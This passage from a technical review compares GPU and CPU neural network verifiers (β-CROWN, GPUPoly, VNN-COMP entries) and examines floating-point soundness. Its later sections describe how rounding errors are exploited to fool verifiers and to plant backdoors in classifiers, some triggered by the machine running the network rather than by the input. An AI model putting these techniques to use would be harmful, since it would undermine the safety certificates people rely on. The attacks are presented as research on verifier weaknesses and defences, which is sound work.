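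PyTorch's weak use of multiple cores inflates the GPU's advantage. Sixteen cores cut β-CROWN's average time by only 3% to 11% compared with one core, and Wang and colleagues suspect PyTorch's implementation is the cause. With perfect scaling, 16 cores would handle about 506 subproblems per second on Base, and the GPU's speedup would shrink from 56 times to 3.5 times. On Deep, 16 cores would finish in about 3 seconds, faster than the GPU. No real program scales perfectly, but a verifier written for many cores might have run much faster on the CPU.

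The size of the networks has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues call all three networks very small and expect a larger GPU speedup on bigger ones, where each bound involves more arithmetic. They write that the performance in their test "does not only come from GPU acceleration" and that the GPU adds at least a factor of two.

### Adding the GPU first

The size of each contribution could depend on the order in which the changes come. The figures above change the algorithm first and the processor second. Other published results on the same networks allow the reverse order, because Lagrangian decomposition solves BaBSR's relaxation on a GPU, at first with BaBSR's own splitting rule. Dividing the average times that Wang and colleagues list gives:

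| Change | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver on a CPU to Lagrangian decomposition on a GPU | 2.9 times | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| BaBSR's splitting rule to FSB | 2.6 times | 3.1 times | 25 times |
| Lagrangian decomposition to β-CROWN | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |

Moving to the GPU made verification 3 to 10 times faster, close to the speedup it gave β-CROWN. This is a high estimate of the hardware's contribution, because the move also replaced the LP solver with a different algorithm. The splitting rule gave about the same speedup as the GPU on Base and a larger one on Deep, where it cut the average time from 266 to 10.5 seconds.

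The last row weakens the case for bound propagation in particular. When both methods run on a GPU and use FSB, β-CROWN is only about twice as fast as the decomposition method, which works on the LP relaxation. β-CROWN's much larger lead over BaBSR comes mostly from choosing better splits and not calling an LP solver at every node, and the decomposition method does both.

Still, a better algorithm could make up for the lack of a GPU. On all three networks, β-CROWN on a single CPU core was 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as *Fast and Complete* with a GPU. It also timed out on fewer properties, 8 in total compared with 27. The β-CROWN run used the better splitting rule, but it remains ahead after the correction described above.

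### Why batching needed better bounds

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues tested two of the ingredients, batching and slope tuning, more cleanly by switching them on separately. All the runs used BaBSR's splitting rule, one core of an Intel i7-7700K and, where the method could use it, a GTX 1080 Ti. The test has more properties than the one above, and the Base properties are grouped by how long BaBSR needed into easy (up to 800 seconds), medium (800 to 2,400) and hard (more than 2,400).

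| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 s | 1,335 s | 2,875 s | 3,326 s | 2,855 s |
| Batching only | 587 s | 1,470 s | 3,014 s | 3,457 s | 2,999 s |
| Tuning only | 94 s | 362 s | 1,384 s | 737 s | 287 s |
| Both | 12 s | 42 s | 634 s | 375 s | 82 s |

With batching only, the program bounded 200 or 400 subproblems at a time but left the slopes at their fixed values. It was slightly slower than BaBSR in every comparison because the GPU computed bounds quickly, but they were so loose that splitting hardly improved them.

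With tuning only, the program bounded one subproblem at a time on the GPU and was 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR. When it also bounded many subproblems at once, it was 4.5 to 44 times as fast as BaBSR.

The speedup therefore can't be split into separate factors for batching and tuning, because the gain from batching depends on whether the slopes are tuned. On the easy properties, batching alone gives a factor of 0.89, a slight slowdown, and tuning alone gives 5.6. These multiply to about 5, but the measured factor for both together is 44, so batching makes a verifier with tuned slopes 8 times as fast. A large batch is useful only if the bounds are tight enough to discard many of its subproblems.

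Timeouts again limit the measured speedup on the hardest problems. The full method timed out on 13% of the hard Base properties, and those timeouts alone bring its average time to at least 468 seconds. It could therefore have been at most about 6 times as fast as BaBSR on these properties, however quickly it solved the rest.

The "tuning only" runs still used the GPU, so they don't show what tuning would achieve on a CPU. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the full method without a GPU on one, two, four and eight cores. On one core it was still much faster than BaBSR and competitive with Lu and Kumar's verifier, which used a GPU to run the network that chooses its splits. More cores helped, though less than proportionally, because the matrix products don't divide perfectly among cores. Eight cores were still much slower than one core with the GPU, especially on Wide and Deep. The later β-CROWN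 runs followed the same pattern, with the method beating LP-based search on a CPU and the GPU adding a large further gain.

### The much larger speedups of GPUPoly

Müller and colleagues report that GPUPoly is between 190 and 68,000 times as fast as DeepPoly on a CPU. The two programs have the same precision and prove the same properties, so it is tempting to credit the hardware with the whole difference. These are the median times in their comparison on 500 images per dataset:

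| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly, CPU | GPUPoly, GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | Normal | 8.3 s | 9.1 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | Normal | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,010 | Normal | 15 s | 8.0 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,000 | Certified | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,000 | Certified | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
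| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | Certified | 309 s | 4.5 ms | 68,000 |

(The ratios of these medians start at about 900, so the figure of 190 must come from some other statistic.)

GPUPoly's speedup over DeepPoly jumps when the networks change from normal to certified training. GPUPoly uses quick interval bounds to find stable neurons it can skip, and it drops others during a backward pass once their bounds are good enough, whereas DeepPoly completes every pass. Certified training makes most ReLUs stable, so GPUPoly avoids nearly all the work on these networks. Hardware doesn't explain the jump, because a CPU program could skip the same work.

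The median runtimes also overstate GPUPoly's speed on these networks. The shortcut works for most images, but when it fails, the run can take orders of magnitude longer than the median.

That leaves a factor of about 1,000 on the normally trained networks, some of which comes from how the programs store coefficients. For convolutional layers, DeepPoly stores every coefficient with the index of its neuron, which prevents the CPU from processing several coefficients with one instruction. GPUPoly works out in advance which neurons can affect a given neuron, a group called the dependence set. It then packs the coefficients for that set into small dense matrices, which suit a GPU.

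Packing makes no difference in a fully connected layer, where every neuron depends on all the neurons before it. Yet the fully connected networks have ratios of 920 and 1,900, and they are only about the size of Base. Skipping stable neurons probably explains part of this. The GPU should also help more here than in β-CROWN's search on Deep, because passes from hidden layers use more of its capacity. DeepPoly ran on the faster CPU, with 14 cores at 2.6 GHz, so an unusually slow processor doesn't explain the ratios. But the comparison doesn't include GPUPoly's new algorithms running on a CPU, so the GPU's share of the speedup is unknown.

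### Hardware of equal cost

All these tests compare a GPU with whatever CPU the researchers had, while the machines in VNN-COMP all cost the same. Kaulen and colleagues describe the three options for 2025, which stayed the same in 2026:

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| m5 | 64 | 256 GB | None |
| g5 | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| p3 | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |

A team that picks g5 over m5 gets a GPU but half the processors and memory. A virtual CPU is usually one of two threads on a core, so at these prices an A10G costs about as much as 16 cores. β-CROWN's hypothetical 3.5-times lead over 16 perfectly used cores is therefore a rough equal-cost estimate for Base, although that test used an RTX 3090 rather than an A10G.

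No team chose p3 in either year. In 2025, the seven ranked tools finished as follows:

| Place | Tool | Machine | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | g5 | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | g5 | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| 3 | PyRAT | m5 | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| 4 | CORA | g5 | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| 5 | NNV | g5 | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| 6 | nnenum | m5 | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| 7 | SobolBox | m5 | 593.3 | 1,439 |

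GPU entries took the top two places, but PyRAT came third on a CPU machine. It solved 81% as many instances as the winner and finished ahead of two tools that ran on GPU machines. PyRAT passes zonotopes, a kind of many-sided region, through the network and can split either the inputs or the ReLUs. Its team chose the CPU machine, although PyRAT can also use a GPU.

A tool gets the same points for any correct answer within the time limit, so a tenfold speedup helps only on problems where the tool would otherwise run out of time. Many of the limits are short, such as 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems and 20 seconds for a set of sentence classifiers. A GPU should matter more under these limits than under the one-hour limit of the β-CROWN test. On Base, one CPU core averaged 110 seconds per solved property, while the GPU averaged about 10.

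The choice of problems may also favor GPUs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks have millions of weights. When preparing the CIFAR-100 problems, the team removed those that plain CROWN could verify, and ran this check on a GPU because the networks were so large.

Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT moved to g5 in 2026 and came third again. The ranking doesn't show how much the GPU helped, because the tool, its rivals and some of the problems had all changed.

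Comparisons within the 2026 field are more informative, and they don't all favor the GPU:

- Stony Brook University had two entries by largely the same people. Vibecheck, which they wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, searches on a GPU and came second. Their older nnenum, which uses an LP solver on a CPU, came eleventh. The two tools differ in their methods as well as their hardware, and nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks.
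- Vanderbilt University entered NNV, a MATLAB tool that does most of its work on the CPU, and n2v, a new version built on PyTorch. NNV came fifth and n2v eighth.
- SuperSimple, which tries CROWN and α-CROWN and then gives up, came ninth on the CPU machine. That put it ahead of nnenum on the same hardware and ahead of two GPU entries, ACT and Agate. Agate lost points to a bug in its counterexamples, and its method was basic interval propagation.

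SuperSimple's result fits the β-CROWN measurements, since good bounds on a CPU beat crude bounds on a GPU. But no competition entry runs the same tool on both the CPU and the GPU machine, so the competition can show which combination of method and hardware does best for the money but not how much each contributes.

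## How did GPUs change the way verifiers are designed?

GPUs can bound many subproblems at once if each bound takes only simple steps and little memory to compute. Verifiers designed for GPUs search far more subproblems than LP-based verifiers, but with a looser bound on each. On the hard properties of the Base network, BaBSR explored 1,843 branches on average, while the GPU verifier of Xu and colleagues explored 96,755.

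### Many loose bounds instead of a few tight ones

The factor of 52 between those counts exaggerates how loose the GPU verifier's bounds are. BaBSR timed out on 35% of the hard properties and the GPU verifier on 13%, and the branch count of a search that times out mostly reflects how fast the program runs. The easy and medium properties allow a fairer comparison, because almost every search finished. All three verifiers below use BaBSR's splitting rule:

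| Bounding method | Branches, easy | Time per branch, easy | Branches, medium | Time per branch, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver on the CPU | 585 | 893 ms | 1,471 | 908 ms |
| Lagrangian decomposition on the GPU | 1,371 | 11 ms | 6,482 | 8.0 ms |
| Tuned bound propagation on the GPU | 2,589 | 4.6 ms | 9,233 | 4.6 ms |

Bound propagation needed four to six times as many branches as the LP solver to settle the same properties, but each branch took about 1/200 as long. Lagrangian decomposition needed fewer branches than bound propagation but was slower overall. A tighter bound reduces total time only if it cuts the number of branches by a larger factor than it raises the time per branch.

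Earlier verifiers split one subproblem at a time. Xu and colleagues' program keeps a pool of unsolved subproblems and works in rounds:

1. Take up to n subproblems from the pool, where n is 400 for Base and 200 for Wide and Deep.
2. Score the unstable ReLUs of all these subproblems in parallel, and choose one ReLU to split in each.
3. Make both halves of every subproblem, up to 2n in total.
4. Bound all the halves in one batch, with up to ten tuning steps.
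5. Discard the halves with a positive bound and return the rest to the pool.

If the property holds, batching wastes almost no work, because the verifier has to prove every subproblem eventually and the order makes no difference. But if the property is false, a search that takes the most promising subproblem first might reach a counterexample after computing fewer bounds than a batched search.

Batches also start out small. The pool begins with one subproblem and at best doubles each round, so filling a batch of 400 takes at least nine rounds. A verifier can fill the batch sooner by splitting several ReLUs of one subproblem at once, since eight splits make 256 subproblems, but two or three splits might have been enough to settle some of them.

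### Why most intermediate bounds stay fixed

Splitting one ReLU can narrow the range of every other neuron, but Wang and colleagues compute most of the intermediate bounds only once, to save time.

Memory is another reason to keep these bounds fixed, because a backward pass from a hidden layer needs one row of coefficients per neuron. If that layer and the one before it each have 10,000 neurons, the coefficient matrix has 100 million entries. With 32-bit numbers, each subproblem's matrix takes 400 MB, so a 24 GB GPU can hold at most 60 of them. A backward pass from the output needs only one 40 KB row, so the rows for 1,000 subproblems fit in 40 MB.

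Memory would run short even on the small Base network. Its second hidden layer has 1,024 neurons, and the input image has 3,072 numbers. When the backward pass reaches the input, the coefficients for that layer's lower bounds take up 12.6 MB per subproblem, or 12.9 GB for Wang and colleagues' batch of 1,024. The upper bounds take up as much again, so the total exceeds their GPU's 24 GB. A program could process the neurons in smaller groups, but bounding the layer would still take about a thousand times as much arithmetic as bounding the output alone.

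β-CROWN shares slopes among the neurons of a layer to limit the number of variables, and this saves memory too. If every neuron in the 10,000-neuron layer had its own set of slopes for the layer before, the slopes would fill another 400 MB array. The gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps would each take up as much again, for a total of 1.6 GB. With one set of slopes for the whole layer, each of these arrays shrinks to a single row.

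Tighter intermediate bounds aren't always worth the time they take, even when the verifier computes them only once. Wang and colleagues tried leaving out the initial tuning of these bounds. On Deep, the average search grew from 41 branches to 100, but the average time fell from 5.7 to 5.2 seconds. On the harder Base and Wide properties, the verifier was 16% to 18% slower without the tuning.

Even with these savings, far fewer subproblems fit in a batch when the network is large. On the same GPU, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 subproblems for some small CIFAR-10 networks, 10 for a convolutional network with about 62,000 neurons, and 8 for a residual network.

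### Storing only the coefficients that matter

General tensor libraries waste much of this limited memory on convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the layer before. Suppose two neighboring layers each have 32 × 32 positions and 32 channels, or 32,768 neurons. With a 3 × 3 filter, a neuron depends on 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 neurons in the layer before, less than 1% of them. The full coefficient matrix would take 4.3 GB, almost all of it zeros, and a routine for dense arrays stores and multiplies those zeros.

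In GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues store coefficients only for the neurons in the window, the dependence set. The window grows as the backward pass moves toward the input. If it is w neurons wide in one layer, its width in the layer before is

(w − 1)s + f

where f is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the distance the filter moves between neighboring outputs. Starting from a single neuron, 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 give widths of 3, 5 and 7. If all the layers have the size above, each neuron's row has 288, then 800, then 1,568 coefficients, and the whole matrix takes 38, 105 and 206 MB.

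GPUPoly doesn't need to store an index for every coefficient, because all the windows for a layer have the same size and each neuron's position determines where its window lies. In effect, it runs a separate small transposed convolution for each neuron.

GPUPoly also skips stable neurons, since tighter bounds can't improve their relaxation. It works in four steps:

1. Pass intervals forward through the network to get rough bounds on every neuron.
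2. At each ReLU layer, start a backward pass only for the neurons that still look unstable.
3. Recompute their bounds regularly during the pass, and drop any neuron that turns out to be stable.
4. Use the new bounds to update the intervals of later layers, then go on to the next ReLU layer.

Dropping neurons leaves gaps in the coefficient matrix, and a GPU works best on a matrix without gaps. GPUPoly closes these gaps by marking each row with 1 if it should stay and 0 if it should go, then computing a running total of the marks. For the marks 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the totals are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, so the rows to keep move to positions 1, 2 and 3. The GPU can compute all the totals in parallel, and each thread then copies its row to its new position. If the matrix is too big for the GPU's memory, GPUPoly can use the same method to process it in chunks.

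As with smaller networks, this saves the most work when the network has had certified training. On a residual network with 558,000 neurons and certified training, the median time was 16.9 milliseconds. On a network of the same design trained only to resist known attacks, it was 397 seconds, even though the input region was smaller. A branch-and-bound search could hardly repeat such a long calculation for every subproblem.

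### Using several GPUs

Large language models became too big for a single GPU years ago, so their developers found ways to split a model across many. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two of these techniques to the auto_LiRPA library and tested them on two 48 GB GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients, and the GPUs add up their partial results. The largest test network had 4,096 inputs, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and over a billion weights. Peak memory was 13.5 GB on each GPU, compared with 26.8 GB when using a single GPU.

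Tensor parallelism works less well on deeper networks. Exact intermediate bounds inside the divided layers would require extra communication between the GPUs, so the program uses interval bounds there, which are sound but quickly become loose. On MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, the output bounds differed from the single-GPU bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of the weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before computing the layer, and deletes that half afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds match the single-GPU bounds to the last bit. On networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

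However, neither figure comes from a branch-and-bound search, where the slopes take up much more memory than the weights. On a six-layer MNIST network, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 increased peak memory from 212 MB to 1,537 MB, or about 0.37 MB for each extra subproblem. Four more subproblems therefore need about as much memory as all the network's weights, which take 1.5 MB. Sharding the weights did not save memory in this setting, and on a CIFAR-100 network with 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, it slightly increased the memory each GPU needed.

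Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory but not running time, so their tests don't show how much the communication slows the verifier down. Every network they tested also fit on one GPU. As next steps, they suggest dividing the slopes among GPUs and giving each GPU its own part of the search. The second idea should be easier, because the subproblems are independent and dividing them doesn't loosen any bounds.

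### Back to tighter bounds

A verifier that keeps its intermediate bounds fixed still uses the ranges it computed before making any splits, even deep in its search. These ranges lead to loose relaxations, so the verifier needs more splits. Recent versions of α,β-CROWN therefore do more work on each subproblem, using methods that still run in batches.

GCP-CROWN tightens bounds with cuts from the CPLEX solver, but on large networks CPLEX may not find any cuts before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduced BICCOS, which derives cuts from the verifier's own branch-and-bound search.

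Suppose the search has proved the subproblem in which ReLUs 1 and 3 both output zero. In terms of the 0-or-1 variables δ from the MILP encoding, no counterexample can have δ₁ = δ₃ = 0, so every counterexample satisfies

δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1

Some inputs may well violate this inequality, but the verifier can still add it as a cut because it has already shown that those inputs are safe. The cut resembles the clauses that an SMT solver learns, but because it is a linear inequality, the verifier can include it in a backward pass.

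In this form, the cut doesn't help the rest of the same search. Every other subproblem in the search tree differs from the proved one in at least one split, so it satisfies the cut already. BICCOS gets around this in two ways:

- It tries to shorten the cut. If ReLU 3 being off is enough to prove the property, the cut becomes δ₃ = 1, which can tighten bounds wherever the search hasn't yet split that ReLU. The program scores the influence of each neuron to decide which ones to drop.
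- Before the main search, it grows many shallow trees with different splits. A cut from one tree can then help in another.

Batching also influenced how BICCOS applies its cuts. Once a subproblem has split ReLU 3, δ₃ is a constant in that subproblem's cuts. Rewriting the cuts separately for thousands of subproblems would be slow, so BICCOS changes how the backward pass treats split neurons, which lets the whole batch share one set of cuts. It can produce hundreds of useful cuts during a search. It verified more properties than other leading tools on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, whose networks were too large for the cuts from CPLEX.

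*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens the intermediate bounds without repeating the backward passes. For each neuron, the first pass produces a linear function of the input that bounds it. These functions remain valid after a split, so the verifier only needs to minimize them again over a smaller region.

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a subproblem with the split x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0. Another neuron has the input z = x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least −3.5 over the original box. The method can improve this bound in two ways:

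- **Relaxed clipping** shrinks the box. Since x₂ is at most 1, the split requires x₁ ≥ 0, and by the same argument x₂ ≥ 0. Over the smaller box, z is at least −0.5.
- **Complete clipping** uses the split itself, with a multiplier β ≥ 0 as in β-CROWN. The lower bound on z is β − 0.5 − |1 − β| − |2 − β|. This formula changes slope only at β = 1 and β = 2, and its maximum is 0.5, at β = 2. The neuron is therefore stable.

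Complete clipping finds the best multiplier by sorting the points where the slope changes, so it needs no gradient steps. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time and may stop slightly short of the best bound. Zhou and colleagues compared the method with Gurobi's simplex method, limited to ten iterations per LP. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds with similar accuracy.

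Relaxed clipping needs even less computation, because it uses the same smaller box for every neuron. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the bounds by full propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while minimizing the stored functions over the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

The verifier can also use the output bound to shrink the box. If a linear function of x is a lower bound on f, no counterexample can lie where that function is positive, so the verifier can cut off that part.

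Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. The α,β-CROWN team, in its description for Kaulen and colleagues, writes that the method can cut both problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying a Lyapunov function, which shows that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

### Which of these choices would suit a CPU?

Using many loose bounds would also make sense on a CPU, where β-CROWN was still much faster than BaBSR. But one CPU core would need nearly two hours to process 200,000 branches on Base, compared with about two minutes on the GPU. Cuts and clipping could therefore be even more useful on a CPU, because each branch they avoid saves more time.

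Large batches mainly suit GPUs. A CPU runs far fewer threads, so a verifier on a CPU could take the most promising subproblems first, tune each one for as long as needed, and simplify the cuts separately for each.

Memory is less of a constraint on a CPU: the CPU machine in VNN-COMP has about ten times as much memory as the GPU that most teams choose. A CPU verifier would therefore have more room for separate slopes and less need for sharding. Keeping most intermediate bounds fixed would still make sense, because recomputing them takes so much arithmetic.

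Both of GPUPoly's main ideas, packing the coefficients and skipping stable neurons, would work on a CPU too.

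## Are proofs computed on GPUs numerically sound?

Most proofs computed on GPUs are not strictly sound. The proofs in the earlier sections are about real numbers, but GPU verifiers usually compute them in 32-bit floating point, which rounds the result of nearly every operation. A lower bound of 0.0000001 proves that f is positive only if the rounding errors add up to less than that, and few verifiers check this. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout.

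### Why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 returns 16,777,216. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Rounding errors are usually much smaller than this. In a sum of 3,072 products, the worst possible error is about 0.02% of the sum of the products' absolute values. But a network adds millions of products, and a later layer can magnify an earlier layer's error.

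GPU libraries don't guarantee the order in which numbers are added. To add a long list quickly, many threads each add part of it and then combine their results. How the list is divided depends on the chip, the size of the arrays and the algorithm used. Some algorithms also change the arithmetic itself, such as Winograd convolution, which uses fewer multiplications but has larger rounding errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran the first layer of a network through five of PyTorch's implementations of convolution, and the outputs differed slightly.

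A verifier could guard against rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. NVIDIA's chips have instructions for this, but PyTorch's operations round to the nearest floating-point number and have no setting to change the rounding direction.

### The verifier's arithmetic and the network's arithmetic

Rounding can make a proof wrong in two ways. The verifier's own rounding errors can push a bound above zero when the true bound is negative. The bound can also be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, while rounding in the deployed network produces a different answer.

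*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives examples of errors in the verifier. Its attacks exploit rounding in the calculation of the certified radius, the distance within which an image's label supposedly can't change. They find misclassified images inside that radius, even when it is calculated for an unaltered test image.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't protect the deployed network from rounding errors. Murray tested a formally verified program by Tobler and colleagues that uses exact fractions to bound how fast the gap between the top class and each rival can shrink as the input moves. If that bound is L and every gap at x is larger than Lε, no input within ε of x can change the label. Murray found inputs that broke this guarantee when the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic, but only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is too small to matter in practice. At the usual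 values of ε, a search found no violations in three ordinarily trained networks.

That changed when Murray tampered with the MNIST network's weights, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors about a million times bigger than before. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network invalidated 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them.

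### Attacks on verifiers

The first systematic attacks were on MIPVerify, a verifier that passes a MILP to Gurobi on the CPU. Jia and Rinard left the network alone and looked for images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove:

1. Change the brightness of a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove that its label is safe. A further change of 10⁻⁷ makes the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the worst image in the box around it, where the correct class is barely ahead.
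3. Add tiny random changes to that image, keeping those that reduce the lead, until rounding errors tip it into another class.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, and it succeeded in 82 of 320 cases:

| How PyTorch ran the convolutions | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
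| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The two ordinary GPU methods failed less often than the CPU methods, so running a network on a GPU isn't a problem in itself. Winograd, which gives up accuracy for speed, failed by far the most often.

Looser bounds gave some protection against numerical errors. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the images that Jia and Rinard had moved to the edge. To make CROWN certify a network incorrectly, they had to build one in which each ReLU was either always on or always off in the tested region, so CROWN's bounds had no slack to absorb the errors. CROWN certified this network, but each of the five implementations misclassified some input in the region.

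Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed their own network in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. One of its neurons computes ω − ω + 1 for certain inputs, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. Even 64-bit arithmetic loses the 1 unless it is added last. The network adds it last and gets 1, but the solver may add the terms in another order and get 0. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of weights with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. MIPVerify wrongly reported every combination safe with all three solvers.

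Such a neuron can serve as a backdoor. Zombori and colleagues attached one to an MNIST classifier and made it respond to a bright pixel in the top left corner, which is always black in the real images. A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so they also built versions that spread it over 20 or 50 layers, with average weights of about 6.5 or 2.1. Adding a little noise to the weights defeats this particular attack.

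Murray reports that Szász and colleagues later planted backdoors triggered by the machine running the network instead of by the input. For example, a neuron that computes ω + 1 − ω returns 1 or 0 depending on the order of addition or the number of digits kept, and later layers can use that value as a switch. The network can then behave well on the machine where it is tested and badly on the one where it is deployed. A proof about real numbers covers only the switch setting that exact arithmetic would produce.

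### Outward rounding on a GPU

GPUPoly was designed to handle rounding in both the verifier and the network. Müller and colleagues replaced each coefficient in the backward pass with an interval that contains its true value. Murray describes how the code multiplies and adds these intervals. With three-digit decimal numbers, a coefficient of 1/3 and a weight of 1.3, it would go like this:

1. Store the coefficient as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334.
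2. Multiply both ends by 1.3 and round to the nearest three-digit number, giving 0.433 and 0.434.
3. Move each end outward by one unit in the last digit, giving 0.432 and 0.435. This step allows for rounding in the network itself.
4. Add the result to the running total, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If the total was 5.21, the new interval runs from 5.64 to 5.65. The exact answer, 5.6433…, lies inside it.

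A negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval, so the program also has to compare the products. Müller and colleagues report that handling intervals this way doubles the memory GPUPoly needs and more than doubles its arithmetic. They couldn't use the standard matrix libraries, whose routines can't round outward, so they wrote their own multiply-and-add operation and used NVIDIA's CUTLASS templates to divide the matrices into blocks.

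The intervals can also become too wide to prove anything. GPUPoly certifies a network that runs at the same precision as GPUPoly itself, so certifying a 32-bit network means running the analysis in 32 bits. Murray tried this on five networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of test images that were both correctly classified and certified:

| Network | GPUPoly, 64-bit | GPUPoly, 32-bit | GPUPoly, modified | Murray's method |
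|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 96.73 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 17.49 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 0.00 | 52.13 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 70.06 |

GPUPoly lost no certificates when it used outward rounding in 64-bit arithmetic. But those certificates apply to a network that also runs in 64 bits, and people usually run networks in 32 bits or fewer. Many GPUs, including the RTX 3090, are also far slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 32-bit.

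The modified version runs the analysis in 64 bits but widens each product by the rounding error possible in a 32-bit network. It ignores most of the error in 32-bit additions, so its figures are too favorable. Even so, it loses most of its certificates on three networks. Every product adds a little width, and the backward pass multiplies these widths from layer to layer.

Murray's own method keeps the real-number proof and bounds the network's rounding errors separately. It first bounds how far rounding can move the gap between two classes, both at x and anywhere within ε of x. If those two errors are at most E₁ and E₂, the label is safe when

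gap − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

The bound holds for any order of addition. In the version shown in the table, Murray's method took 5 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop CPU, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on an A10 GPU. The networks were trained for this kind of proof, which favors Murray's method, but GPUPoly had to cover a smaller region around each image. Murray's program handles only fully connected networks, and its theory doesn't cover Winograd-style shortcuts. Neither it nor the modified GPUPoly certifies anything for networks that run in 16 bits.

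### PyRAT and software verifiers

According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), PyRAT also rounds outward, but only on the CPU. For each operation, it computes two floating-point numbers with the exact result between them. Users can turn this off to make the analysis faster. The tool's entry in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) also limits the claim of floating-point soundness to the CPU. The 2025 description in Kaulen and colleagues mentions both floating-point soundness and fast GPU computation, but doesn't explain whether PyRAT can now provide them together. Outward rounding accounts only for rounding errors in PyRAT's own arithmetic, so the resulting theorem is still about the network in real numbers.

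Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. In a C program the order of operations is explicit, so a proof can take rounding into account.

One example is the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), which should never decrease as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of the third 32-bit number after 15 is about 0.93749994. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be wrong for the real program.

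Manino and colleagues ran eight leading software verifiers on these programs. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11% of them and incorrectly for 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even a perfect tool of this kind would prove properties only of the C code, not of a GPU library that adds the same numbers in a different order.

### Solvers also round

LP and MILP solvers have the same weakness. They normally use 64-bit floating point and deliberately tolerate small errors. By default, Gurobi stops solving an LP once no variable can improve the objective at a rate above about 10⁻⁶, so the true minimum can be slightly lower than the one it reports.

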